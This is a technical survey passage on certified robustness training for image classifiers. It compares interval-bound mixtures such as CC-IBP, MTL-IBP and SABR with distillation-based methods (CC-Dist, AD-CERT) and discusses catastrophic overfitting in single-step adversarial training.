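*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) is the most recent comparison, and it applies the same automated tuning to every method. At ε = 8/255, plain IBP is still competitive and is among the best choices for high standard accuracy. At small ε, SABR gives the highest standard accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, while MTL-IBP, which adds the attack loss to the IBP loss, certifies slightly more images.

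Kaulen and colleagues left out the other four methods. COLT and IBP-R are now mainly historical baselines, and their published CIFAR-10 results are worse than those of later methods. TAPS and STAPS are still used as baselines in *CTBENCH* (2024), a shared library and benchmark. TAPS still has the strongest seven-layer result that Balauca and colleagues list for MNIST at ε = 0.1, with 98.52% certified accuracy.

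## Weighted mixtures of attack loss and bound loss

SABR and TAPS reach a loss between the attack loss and the bound loss by reducing what the intervals have to cover. A simpler method is to compute both losses in the usual way and take a weighted average. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, with a single coefficient, α, that sets how much the bound counts. The losses are very simple, yet they gave state-of-the-art results in a variety of settings. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to expressivity, their term for a loss's ability to cover the whole range between attack and bound as α changes.

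### What makes a loss expressive

Fix an attack and a method of computing bounds, which here is always IBP. A training loss L(α), with α from 0 to 1, is expressive if

1. L(0) is the attack loss and L(1) is the bound loss;
2. L(α) lies between those two for every α;
3. L(α) is continuous in α and never falls as α rises.

The true worst-case loss also lies between the attack loss and the bound loss, and L(α) is continuous, so for any image some α makes L(α) equal to the worst-case loss. This α differs between images and changes during training, and finding it would require computing the worst-case loss itself. Practitioners instead choose one α for the whole dataset by trial and error.

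Some adjustable losses don't meet the definition. Gowal and colleagues used a sum of clean loss and bound loss weighted by κ, but with zero weight on the bound loss, this is ordinary training with no defence. IBP-R equals the attack loss when its penalty has zero weight, but no choice of weight turns it into the bound loss.

### Mixing margins, losses or logarithms

The three mixtures start from the same ingredients. An attack returns an image, and the network's scores there give the correct class's lead over each rival, z_attack. IBP over the whole perturbation set gives a lower bound on each lead, z_bound. Writing L(z) for the cross-entropy of a list of leads, the attack loss is L(z_attack) and the bound loss is L(z_bound). The mixtures are then

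CC-IBP = L( (1 − α) · z_attack + α · z_bound )
MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L(z_attack) + α · L(z_bound)
Exp-IBP = L(z_attack)^(1 − α) · L(z_bound)^α

CC-IBP mixes the leads before computing the loss, while MTL-IBP computes both losses and mixes those. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses and exponentiates the result, which gives the product above. In a separate study, De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP for resistance to attacks instead of certification.

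All three satisfy the definition. MTL-IBP increases linearly with α from the smaller loss to the larger one. In CC-IBP, IBP's bound on a lead can't exceed the lead at the attacked image, so every blended lead shrinks as α rises, which increases the cross-entropy. The logarithm of Exp-IBP also increases linearly with α, and it always exists because cross-entropy is positive.

SABR, which runs IBP on a small box around the attacked image, also qualifies, with its box ratio λ in the role of α. It reduces to adversarial training at λ = 0 and to IBP training at λ = 1. Each box contains all the smaller ones, because SABR moves the centre inwards only as far as needed to keep the box inside the allowed perturbation region. Larger boxes give intervals that are at least as wide, so the loss never decreases as λ increases.

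The toy network has two classes, so its loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). PGD finds a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, and IBP gives −0.5 and 0.974. With α = 0.1:

- CC-IBP blends the margins to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.4, and the loss at that margin is 0.513.
- MTL-IBP gives 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 0.974 = 0.524.
- Exp-IBP gives 0.474^0.9 × 0.974^0.1 = 0.509.

SABR with λ = 0.1 also gets a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513. On this network it gives the same results as CC-IBP at every setting, because its bound falls linearly as the box grows. In a deep network, the ReLUs make the two methods' results differ.

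The CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for any network, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the leads. A straight line joining two points on a convex curve lies on or above the curve. The MTL-IBP loss is a point on that line, and the CC-IBP loss is the corresponding point on the curve. The Exp-IBP loss can't exceed the MTL-IBP loss either, since a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. With two classes, the Exp-IBP loss is also never larger than the CC-IBP loss, but with more classes either can be larger.

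The three losses differ much more in their gradients, which train the network, than in these values. Each update widens both the margin under attack and the IBP margin, but the losses split the gradient between the two differently. The table gives the share that goes to the IBP margin at α = 0.1, first on the toy network and then for a hypothetical image with a comfortable margin of 5 under attack and a loose IBP margin of −5.

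| Loss | Toy network: loss | Toy network: share on the bound | Margins 5 and −5: share on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.513 | 10% | 10% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.524 | 15% | 94% |
| Exp-IBP | 0.509 | 8% | 2% |

For CC-IBP with two classes, the bound's share of the gradient is always α. MTL-IBP computes the attack loss separately, and this loss is nearly zero once the attack fails by a wide margin, so almost all the remaining gradient goes into tightening the bound. Exp-IBP instead favours the attack loss, because it responds to relative changes and a large bound loss changes little in relative terms. MTL-IBP should therefore need a smaller α than CC-IBP. The values that De Palma used in 2026 mostly fit this. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 they are 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP, and on TinyImageNet they are 0.002 and 0.003, but at ε = 8/255 both are 0.5.

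For any α below 1, the mixture may underestimate the worst-case loss, as SABR may, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. If PGD on the toy network stops after one step, CC-IBP gives a loss of 0.330, while the true worst case is 0.474.

### One training step and its cost

De Palma's 2026 experiments start with one epoch of ordinary training on clean images. Each later step works on a batch of 128 images and goes as follows for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP:

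1. Set the current radius, which rises from 0 to ε during a ramp-up phase and then stays there.
2. Attack each image within that radius. In most settings this is one PGD step from a random starting point, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
3. Evaluate the network on the attacked images to get z_attack, at one forward pass.
4. Run IBP over the whole perturbation set to get z_bound, at the cost of about two forward passes.
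5. Mix with α, at negligible cost.
6. Add a small penalty on the size of the weights and, during the ramp-up, the warm-up penalty of Shi and colleagues. Then send gradients back through steps 3 and 4, at about three backward passes, and update the weights.

This takes about four forward and four backward passes, four times the computation of ordinary training. The single attack step is ten times the radius, so the projection puts nearly every pixel at one end of its allowed range, and the attack returns a corner of the perturbation set.

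On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma instead follows the 2024 recipe of eight smaller attack steps. This takes eleven forward and eleven backward passes in total, the same as ten-step adversarial training. At either setting the bound accounts for only two of the forward passes, so whether training takes little compute depends on the attack.

At the start of the ramp-up, α has no effect because the two losses are equal. Its influence grows as the intervals widen. The ramp-up lasts 80 of the 160 epochs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 80 of 260 at 8/255. In De Palma's experiments, training on a single GPU took from about five hours for CIFAR-10 to about four days for the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

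### What happens as α varies

Lowering α has much the same effect as shrinking SABR's box. De Palma and colleagues found in 2024 that as α decreases, accuracy on clean images and under attack rises steadily, while certified accuracy rises to a peak and then falls.

*CTBENCH* shows how much results change across the range of α by comparing adversarial training (α = 0), MTL-IBP with a tuned α, and plain IBP (α = 1) on the same seven-layer network. These are only roughly three points on one curve, because each method's other settings were also tuned.

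| Setting | Loss | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
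| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial training | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.84 | 19.82 |

The figures under attack come from AutoAttack for adversarial training. For the rest, they come from PGD combined with the verifier's search for counterexamples. The zeros are rough because they are based on the verifier failing on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma's adversarially trained TinyImageNet network did better, with 17.4% of 500 images certified.

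Certified accuracy peaks because it equals accuracy under attack minus the share of images that the verifier can't settle. With plain IBP at 2/255, the verifier leaves 0.11% of test images unsettled, but the network withstands attack on only 56%. MTL-IBP raises accuracy under attack by more than 11 points and leaves 3.28% unsettled, so its certified accuracy is higher. With no bound in the loss, accuracy under attack rises by another 5 points, but the verifier certifies almost nothing.

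The best α also depends on the verifier. De Palma raised the weight on a different part of the loss, which pushed the network towards adversarial training, as lowering α does. Certified accuracy peaked at a lower weight with CROWN and IBP alone than with branch and bound, and De Palma notes that α behaves similarly. Someone who can't run branch and bound should therefore choose a larger α than the published values.

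Those values can be very small. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.01 for CC-IBP in 2024, and in 2026 De Palma found that 0.003 did better. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, α fell from 0.05 to 0.005. De Palma kept lowering α until certified accuracy began to drop. On TinyImageNet this gave 41.28% standard and 26.53% certified accuracy, against 38.71% and 26.18% for the best of the three losses in 2024. On ImageNet it gave 25.94% and 13.69%, against 22.73% and 13.30%, although part of that gain may come from a wider penultimate layer. De Palma chose these settings on the same images used for the final results, as is usual in this field, so gains of a few tenths of a point in certified accuracy mean little.

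Lowering α past the point where certified accuracy peaks can still raise standard accuracy. For a version of CC-IBP that also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, lowering α from 0.005 to 0.003 on TinyImageNet raised standard accuracy from 43.78% to 44.08% but cut certified accuracy from 27.88% to 27.40%.

A bound loss with a weight of only 0.2% can still affect training. In a network trained only on attacks, the intervals can be around a thousand times too wide, which makes the bound loss correspondingly large. If IBP puts the margin at −500, a weight of 0.002 in MTL-IBP adds about 1 to the loss, roughly twice the attack loss on the toy network. The bound loss therefore dominates until the intervals have narrowed, and then its contribution fades.

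### Does expressivity explain the results?

De Palma and colleagues describe expressivity as essential. Their main evidence is that even the simplest expressive losses reached the state of the art. This shows that an elaborate loss is unnecessary, but not that expressivity is necessary. The best evidence on whether it is comes from later comparisons.

De Palma retrained three expressive methods (CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR) and one non-expressive method, IBP-R, using the same code and network. The figures are averages over six runs for CC-IBP and four for each of the others.

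| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: standard (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 | 63.51 | 41.31 | 26.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 63.21 | 41.20 | 26.37 |
| SABR | 79.38 | 63.54 | 41.13 | 26.46 |
| IBP-R | 79.55 | 60.84 | 41.10 | 25.95 |

The three expressive losses perform almost identically, so the exact formula for the mixture seems to matter very little. IBP-R certifies about 2.5 points less on CIFAR-10 but only half a point less on TinyImageNet, which is within the variation between runs. A non-expressive loss can therefore come close when ε is small. It has not yet done so at ε = 8/255, where IBP-R's published result trails the others by about 7 points, although its smaller network may explain part of that gap.

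A plausible reason is that the two regimes need opposite ends of the range. At 8/255, the tuned α is 0.5 for the mixtures and SABR's λ is 0.7, so the bound strongly influences training. IBP-R has no setting that imitates the bound loss, and it fails here. At 2/255, the tuned coefficients are 0.01 or less, and plain IBP fails because it has no attack loss. CTBENCH allows IBP a weight on the clean loss, which gives it an adjustable trade-off, but IBP still certifies 8.4 points less than MTL-IBP. The part of the hypothesis that the evidence supports best is that the losses at either end of the trade-off matter, as well as the ability to adjust it.

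Being expressive doesn't guarantee good results either, as SABR on TinyImageNet shows. The original SABR network reached 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy. CTBENCH retuned it and got 30.58% and 20.96%, about 7 points of certified accuracy behind the simple mixture, MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues had already retrained SABR for their 2024 comparison and reached 38.68% and 25.85%, and De Palma's 2026 runs, with λ = 0.004, closed the gap with MTL-IBP entirely. SABR met the definition of expressivity throughout, and most of the improvement probably came from using a far smaller box, which earlier work could have done but didn't.

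STAPS becomes TAPS when its box grows to full size, so it never reaches the bound loss and falls outside the definition. In CTBENCH it still certifies 64.21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 64.41% for MTL-IBP, although its standard accuracy is 1.8 points lower. On TinyImageNet its certified accuracy is 5.4 points lower than MTL-IBP's. Given what happened to SABR on the same dataset, this gap may be due more to tuning than to STAPS itself.

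De Palma and colleagues found that approximating the worst-case loss more accurately does not necessarily give a better trade-off, so accuracy may not explain why mixtures succeed. In the toy network, PGD finds the exact worst case, so α = 0 is the most accurate choice, yet real networks trained with α = 0 are the ones nobody can certify. This suggests that the bound helps by keeping the intervals narrow enough for a verifier to finish, which an accurate loss estimate does not do. The results for TAPS are consistent with this, since it estimated the loss more accurately than SABR on a small MNIST network, but in CTBENCH it certifies 61.27% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 63.61% for SABR.

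The best results at 2/255 also come from losses that don't strictly meet the definition. For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the attack in this setting searches a region 2.1 times as wide as the perturbation set. The attacked image can then lie outside that set, so its loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss and may even exceed IBP's bound. SABR similarly shrinks the intervals at every ReLU in this setting, so its largest box no longer gives the plain IBP loss. Both changes reduce the bound's influence on training, much as a smaller α does. Continuity and monotonic growth make α easier to tune, but there is no direct evidence that either matters for the trained network. Nobody seems to have tested the conditions one at a time, for instance by training with a loss that has the right endpoints but jumps in the middle.

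Kaulen and colleagues tuned α together with the attack's radius, step count and step size, the training radius, the length of the ramp-up and the penalties. They found that the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy depends on complex interactions among these settings. Two networks trained with the same expressive loss and the same α can therefore reach quite different trade-offs.

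## Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Even a well-tuned mixture has lower standard accuracy than adversarial training, by about 8 points for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Knowledge distillation recovers part of this loss by training a student network to match the outputs or internal activations of an already trained teacher network. The teacher's outputs and activations contain more information about an image than its label does, such as which other classes the image resembles, so the student often generalises better than it would from labels alone.

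An adversarially trained network makes a good teacher because it is more accurate than a certifiable network and harder to attack, but verifiers can prove very little about its robustness. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) proves that a student can be robust to perturbations at least as large as its teacher can withstand. The proof assumes that the student fits the distillation loss perfectly and that the loss also aligns the two networks' input gradients. It can't certify the student here, because that would first require a proof that the teacher is robust. The methods below use the teacher to give the student accuracy and resistance to attack, and rely on interval bounds on the student to make its robustness provable.

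### Matching the teacher's features: CC-Dist

De Palma introduced CC-Dist in February 2026. It adds a second term to CC-IBP, the loss that blends margins under attack with IBP margins. This term compares features, the activations that feed a network's last layer. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 of them. Write tᵢ for the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image, and hᵢ(x′) for the student's i-th feature on an image x′ in the perturbation set. The aim is to keep the worst squared distance between them small:

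D = max over x′ in C(x) of Σ ( hᵢ(x′) − tᵢ )²

Computing this maximum exactly is as impractical as computing the worst-case loss, so De Palma brackets it in the same way. The distance at the attacked image is a lower bound. For an upper bound, IBP gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on each student feature, and the sum uses whichever limit lies further from the teacher's value:

Σ max{ (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² }

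To mix the two, CC-Dist pulls both limits towards the student's features on the attacked image and puts the results into the same formula:

lᵢ(α) = (1 − α) · hᵢ(x_adv) + α · lᵢ
uᵢ(α) = (1 − α) · hᵢ(x_adv) + α · uᵢ

This gives the lower bound at α = 0 and the upper bound at α = 1. It increases continuously in between, so it meets the same conditions as an expressive loss.

The toy network has features h₁ and h₂. Suppose the teacher's features on the clean input are (1, 1). On the PGD input (0.5, 0), the student's features are (0.5, 0.5), and IBP bounds each feature between 0 and 2.

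| Calculation | Student features | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked input | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | each from 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.605 |
| True maximum, at the corner (0.5, 0.5) | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| IBP | each from 0 to 2 | 2 |

PGD found the worst input for classification, but the features move furthest from the teacher's at a different input, so the lower bound is loose even when the attack is perfect.

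CC-IBP's blended margin follows directly from the blended limits. The toy network's last layer adds the two features and subtracts 0.5, and 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.4 is the margin that CC-IBP uses at α = 0.1. De Palma proves that this holds for any network whose last layer is affine, and for this reason uses one α for both terms. The full loss is

CC-Dist = CC-IBP(α) + β · D(α), with β = 5/w

where w is the number of features, so the second term is five times the average squared difference per feature. Training then goes as follows:

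1. Train a teacher with the student's architecture against ten-step PGD, for 30 epochs (100 on TinyImageNet), and freeze it.
2. For each batch, compute the teacher's features on the clean images.
3. Attack the student and run IBP through it, exactly as CC-IBP does. Both calculations produce the student's features on the way.
4. Compute the two terms and update the student's weights.
5. After training, discard the teacher and run branch and bound on the student.

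The certificate concerns only the student, so a bad teacher can make the student worse but can't make the proof wrong.

### Gains over CC-IBP

De Palma trained the standard seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, six times with each loss and allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. The figures are averages. The CC-IBP baseline uses the same code with β set to 0, and ImageNet64 is the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

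| Setting | Loss | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
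| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |

In the three settings with small ε, all three measures improve by more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, only standard accuracy does. The gains of 0.34 points under AutoAttack and 0.16 points in certified accuracy are smaller than the uncertainty in either average. De Palma suggests that the teacher helps less there because it resembles the student less. The teacher's standard accuracy is about 7 points above the student's at 2/255 and 23 points above it at 8/255.

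The comparison slightly favours CC-Dist, because De Palma trained several teachers for each setting and kept the one whose student scored best on the evaluation images, while CC-IBP involves no such choice. The best earlier result at 2/255 is from MTL-IBP as tuned in CTBENCH, and CC-Dist improves on it almost entirely in standard accuracy. Its first run reached 81.55% standard accuracy (2.7 points higher) and 64.60% certified accuracy (0.2 points higher).

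Distillation also adds computing time. Counting the teacher's training, CC-Dist takes about 17% longer to train than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, 70% longer on TinyImageNet and 40% longer on ImageNet64. De Palma estimates from the first 500 images that the students' verification takes 55 to 75% longer, so they are somewhat harder to certify even though more of their images are certified.

### What the teacher contributes

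In one of De Palma's single-run experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing the teacher with one trained only on clean images left the student's standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.48%, but cut its certified accuracy to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reaches with no teacher. CC-Dist uses only the teacher's features on clean images, so the benefit of adversarial training must come from how it shapes those features.

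The exact form of the distance matters much less. Certified accuracy was 64.60% with the full mixture, 64.50% with the distance measured at the clean image, as in ordinary feature distillation, 64.22% with it measured only at the attacked image, and 63.93% with only the IBP end. The mixture's main advantage is that it needs no separate choice for large and small ε.

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a residual network with 50.90% standard accuracy produced a student with 43.03% standard and 26.09% certified accuracy. At the same α, a CNN-7 teacher with 47.18% standard accuracy produced a student with 44.08% standard and 27.40% certified accuracy. The residual network had trained for 30 epochs and the CNN-7 teacher for 100, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teacher size.

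De Palma also added a teacher to three other losses, with a distance suited to each. MTL-Dist adds CC-Dist's feature term to MTL-IBP. SABR-Dist applies the IBP version of the distance to SABR's small box and reuses the bounds SABR already computes. IBP-R-Dist measures the distance only at the attacked image, because IBP-R depends mostly on its attack loss. The table gives averages over four runs, and the brackets show the change from the same loss without a teacher.

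| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: standard (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR-Dist | 81.22 (+1.84) | 64.33 (+0.79) | 43.92 (+2.79) | 27.31 (+0.85) |
| MTL-Dist | 81.69 (+1.82) | 64.09 (+0.88) | 43.85 (+2.65) | 27.26 (+0.89) |
| IBP-R-Dist | 80.96 (+1.41) | 61.74 (+0.90) | 44.19 (+3.09) | 27.02 (+1.07) |

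The gains are about the same size for every loss, including IBP-R, which is not expressive. For certified accuracy, only MTL-Dist's gains clearly exceed the variation between runs. At 8/255, SABR-Dist and MTL-Dist certified slightly fewer images than the same losses without a teacher.

### Matching the teacher's predictions: AD-CERT

A student can also learn from the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a loss of this kind in June 2026, called AD-CERT. It has the form of MTL-IBP, with a comparison to the teacher in place of the attack loss:

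AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL( p ‖ q ) + α · L_IBP
KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ pⱼ · ln( pⱼ / qⱼ )

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image and the student gives the attacked image, respectively, and L_IBP is the ordinary bound loss, which still uses the true label. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. Minimising it is the same as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as the target, because the two losses differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student.

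In MTL-IBP the attack loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, but the KL term can, because it is a different function. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 60%, while the student gives it 99% even on the worst image in the set. The student's worst-case loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.01, but the KL term is 1.18. Melis and colleagues therefore call the term a surrogate lower bound, and AD-CERT doesn't meet the definition of an expressive loss.

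In the same example, the KL term is smallest when the student also gives 60%, which corresponds to a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Ordinary adversarial training has no such finite optimum, since cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the objective smoother.

A finite target may also help because it weakens a conflict between the two parts of MTL-IBP's loss. Doubling the last layer's weights and constants doubles both the margin under attack and IBP's bound. If the margin is positive but the bound is negative, this lowers the attack loss and raises the bound loss. Nobody has tested whether the weaker conflict accounts for AD-CERT's results.

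Melis and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's predictions alone, with no bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student that matched predictions only on clean images reached 89.89% standard accuracy, above the teacher's 88.67%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the student's AutoAttack accuracy was 0.52%. Matching predictions on attacked images gave 73.62% AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255, so robustness passes to the student only if its training includes attacked images. CC-Dist can use a clean-image distance because its CC-IBP term already includes an attack.

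With the bound included, AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 28.19% and 40.06% on TinyImageNet. Its certified accuracy was 0.48 and 0.31 points higher than CC-Dist's published results, but its standard accuracy was 2.34 and 3.72 points lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.84%, against 35.52% for CC-Dist's first run. SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz limit, did better, with 40.39%. On MNIST, AD-CERT beat the best earlier methods by one image in 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.3.

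Melis and colleagues ran AD-CERT more than once only at 8/255, where three runs averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15. The leads at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet are no larger than the effect of ordinary tuning.

RSLAD-CERT, a variant from the same work, adds a second KL term that compares the two networks on the clean image. On average, its standard accuracy was 0.38 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

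### Teachers and students compared

Both studies measured students against their own teachers. In the table, the teacher's figure comes first in each pair.

| Student | Setting | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) | Images tried for the teacher's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 / 81.55 | 73.26 / 70.71 | 1.2 / 64.4 | 500 |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 / 55.13 | 41.62 / 36.80 | 0.0 / 35.8 | 500 |
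| CC-Dist | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 / 43.78 | 34.17 / 32.30 | 17.4 / 32.6 | 500 |
| CC-Dist | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 / 28.17 | 25.34 / 17.87 | 0.0 / 5.6 | 500 |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 79.21 | 72.41 / 68.39 | about 0 / 65.08 | 10 |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 53.69 | 41.99 / 36.69 | about 0 / 35.84 | 10 |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 40.06 | 33.16 / 31.14 | about 0 / 28.19 | 10 |

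Students keep most of their teachers' resistance to attack and get nearly all of their certified robustness from the bound. They lose much more standard accuracy, especially at 8/255 and on ImageNet64.

The teachers' certified figures are weak evidence, especially the "about 0" for AD-CERT's teachers, which rests on ten images. A verifier that could certify 17.4% of all images, De Palma's figure for a similar TinyImageNet teacher, would still certify none of ten random images about 15% of the time.

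De Palma's sample, the first 500 images, is better but isn't representative either. The ImageNet64 student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on those images and 13.96% on all 50,000. The teacher's 0.0% could therefore also understate its certified accuracy on the full set.

### Why the results for CC-Dist disagree

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist with their own code, teachers and verifier, and certified far fewer images than De Palma. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, then certified accuracy, using De Palma's first run.

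| Setting | CC-Dist, De Palma (%) | CC-Dist, rerun (%) | AD-CERT, same set-up as the rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.71 / 64.60 | 69.97 / 59.80 | 68.38 / 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.80 / 35.52 | 35.69 / 34.55 | 36.46 / 35.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.30 / 27.88 | 32.66 / 23.57 | 30.68 / 27.68 |

Chance doesn't explain a drop of 4.8 points at 2/255, since the uncertainty in De Palma's six-run average is only about a quarter of a point. The rerun's networks aren't generally worse either. Their standard accuracy is within about half a point of De Palma's at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and they resist AutoAttack about as well, but they are harder to prove robust. At 2/255, about 10% of images survive AutoAttack without a proof of robustness, compared with 6% in De Palma's run.

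Melis and colleagues point to the teacher as the main remaining difference, because their α and weight penalty match De Palma's. At 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81% across four teachers. The best result came from a PGD teacher trained on De Palma's 30-epoch schedule and is close to De Palma's six-run average of 35.05%, so the teacher could account for most of the gap at this radius. The gap is more than four times as large at the two smaller radii, but they didn't vary the teacher there, so their evidence covers only 8/255.

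Other settings also changed, some in ways that would make a network harder to verify. On TinyImageNet, the rerun's attack searched a region twice as wide as the perturbation set, while De Palma's attack stayed inside the set. The rerun also put a weight of only 0.7 on the robust part of the loss. Both changes reduce the influence of the interval bound.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues list a training radius of 1/255 among their settings, which may be a misprint. If it isn't, the intervals covered only half the radius used in verification. AD-CERT lost little when trained with the same settings, but Melis and colleagues had chosen them for AD-CERT.

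The verifiers also differed: De Palma used OVAL with a limit of 600 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 400 seconds for its branch-and-bound stage. A shorter limit would hurt CC-Dist more than most methods because its students take so long to verify.

De Palma has published the code with sample teachers and students, so a first check needs no training. Running α,β-CROWN on a published CC-Dist student, with the rerun's time limits, would separate the verifier's effect from that of training. If certified accuracy stays near 64.6%, the cause lies in training, and retraining with one change at a time (the teacher, the attack region, the training radius) would identify it.

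That is not enough to rank the two methods, because they strike different balances between standard and certified accuracy. In the rerun at 2/255, CC-Dist had 1.8 points more standard accuracy than AD-CERT, and a larger α might have traded some of that lead for certified accuracy. A fair test would tune α separately for each method, use the same teacher and verifier, and repeat the runs at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, where the published results disagree most.

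## Interval bounds as a cheap aid to adversarial training

Interval bounds can also help a defender who doesn't need a proof. Cutting the attack in adversarial training to a single step saves most of the computation, but robustness to stronger attacks sometimes collapses partway through training. Adding an interval bound to the loss can prevent this collapse and takes less computing time than a five-step attack. It works best at large ε on easy datasets, and it lowers standard accuracy.

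### Training against a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD cut to one step of size ε from the clean image:

x_attack = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Each update then needs two forward and two backward passes, where ten-step PGD needs eleven of each. Two variants add random noise without extra passes. RS-FGSM starts from a random point in the perturbation set, takes a step of 1.25ε and projects the result back into the set. N-FGSM draws each pixel's initial noise from the range −2ε to 2ε, takes a step of ε and skips the projection, so it can train on images well outside the set.

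Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty fast methods in one codebase to measure how much training time they save. With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and with weights averaged over the course of training, N-FGSM took 1,941 seconds and reached 47.77% AutoAttack accuracy, while multi-step PGD took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

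In single-step adversarial training, a network's accuracy under PGD can drop to about zero, often within one epoch, while the network still resists the attack it trains on. This is called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a residual network with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which the collapse happened. Accuracy under three-step PGD climbed to 86%, so testing with that attack would have missed the collapse.

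A one-pixel example shows how a network can resist FGSM and still be easy to fool. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ gives the margin

margin(δ) = 4 · |δ/ε − ½| − 1

The margin is 1 on the clean image, falls to −1 at δ = ε/2 and climbs back to 1 at δ = ε. FGSM moves in the direction that lowers the margin, but its full step lands at δ = ε, where the loss is as low as on the clean image. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches the dip in two steps. Training on the FGSM point does nothing to remove the dip and can even encourage one, because a dip makes the training attack fail. N-FGSM is harder to evade because it starts from noisy points, so its steps land across the whole range, including the dip.

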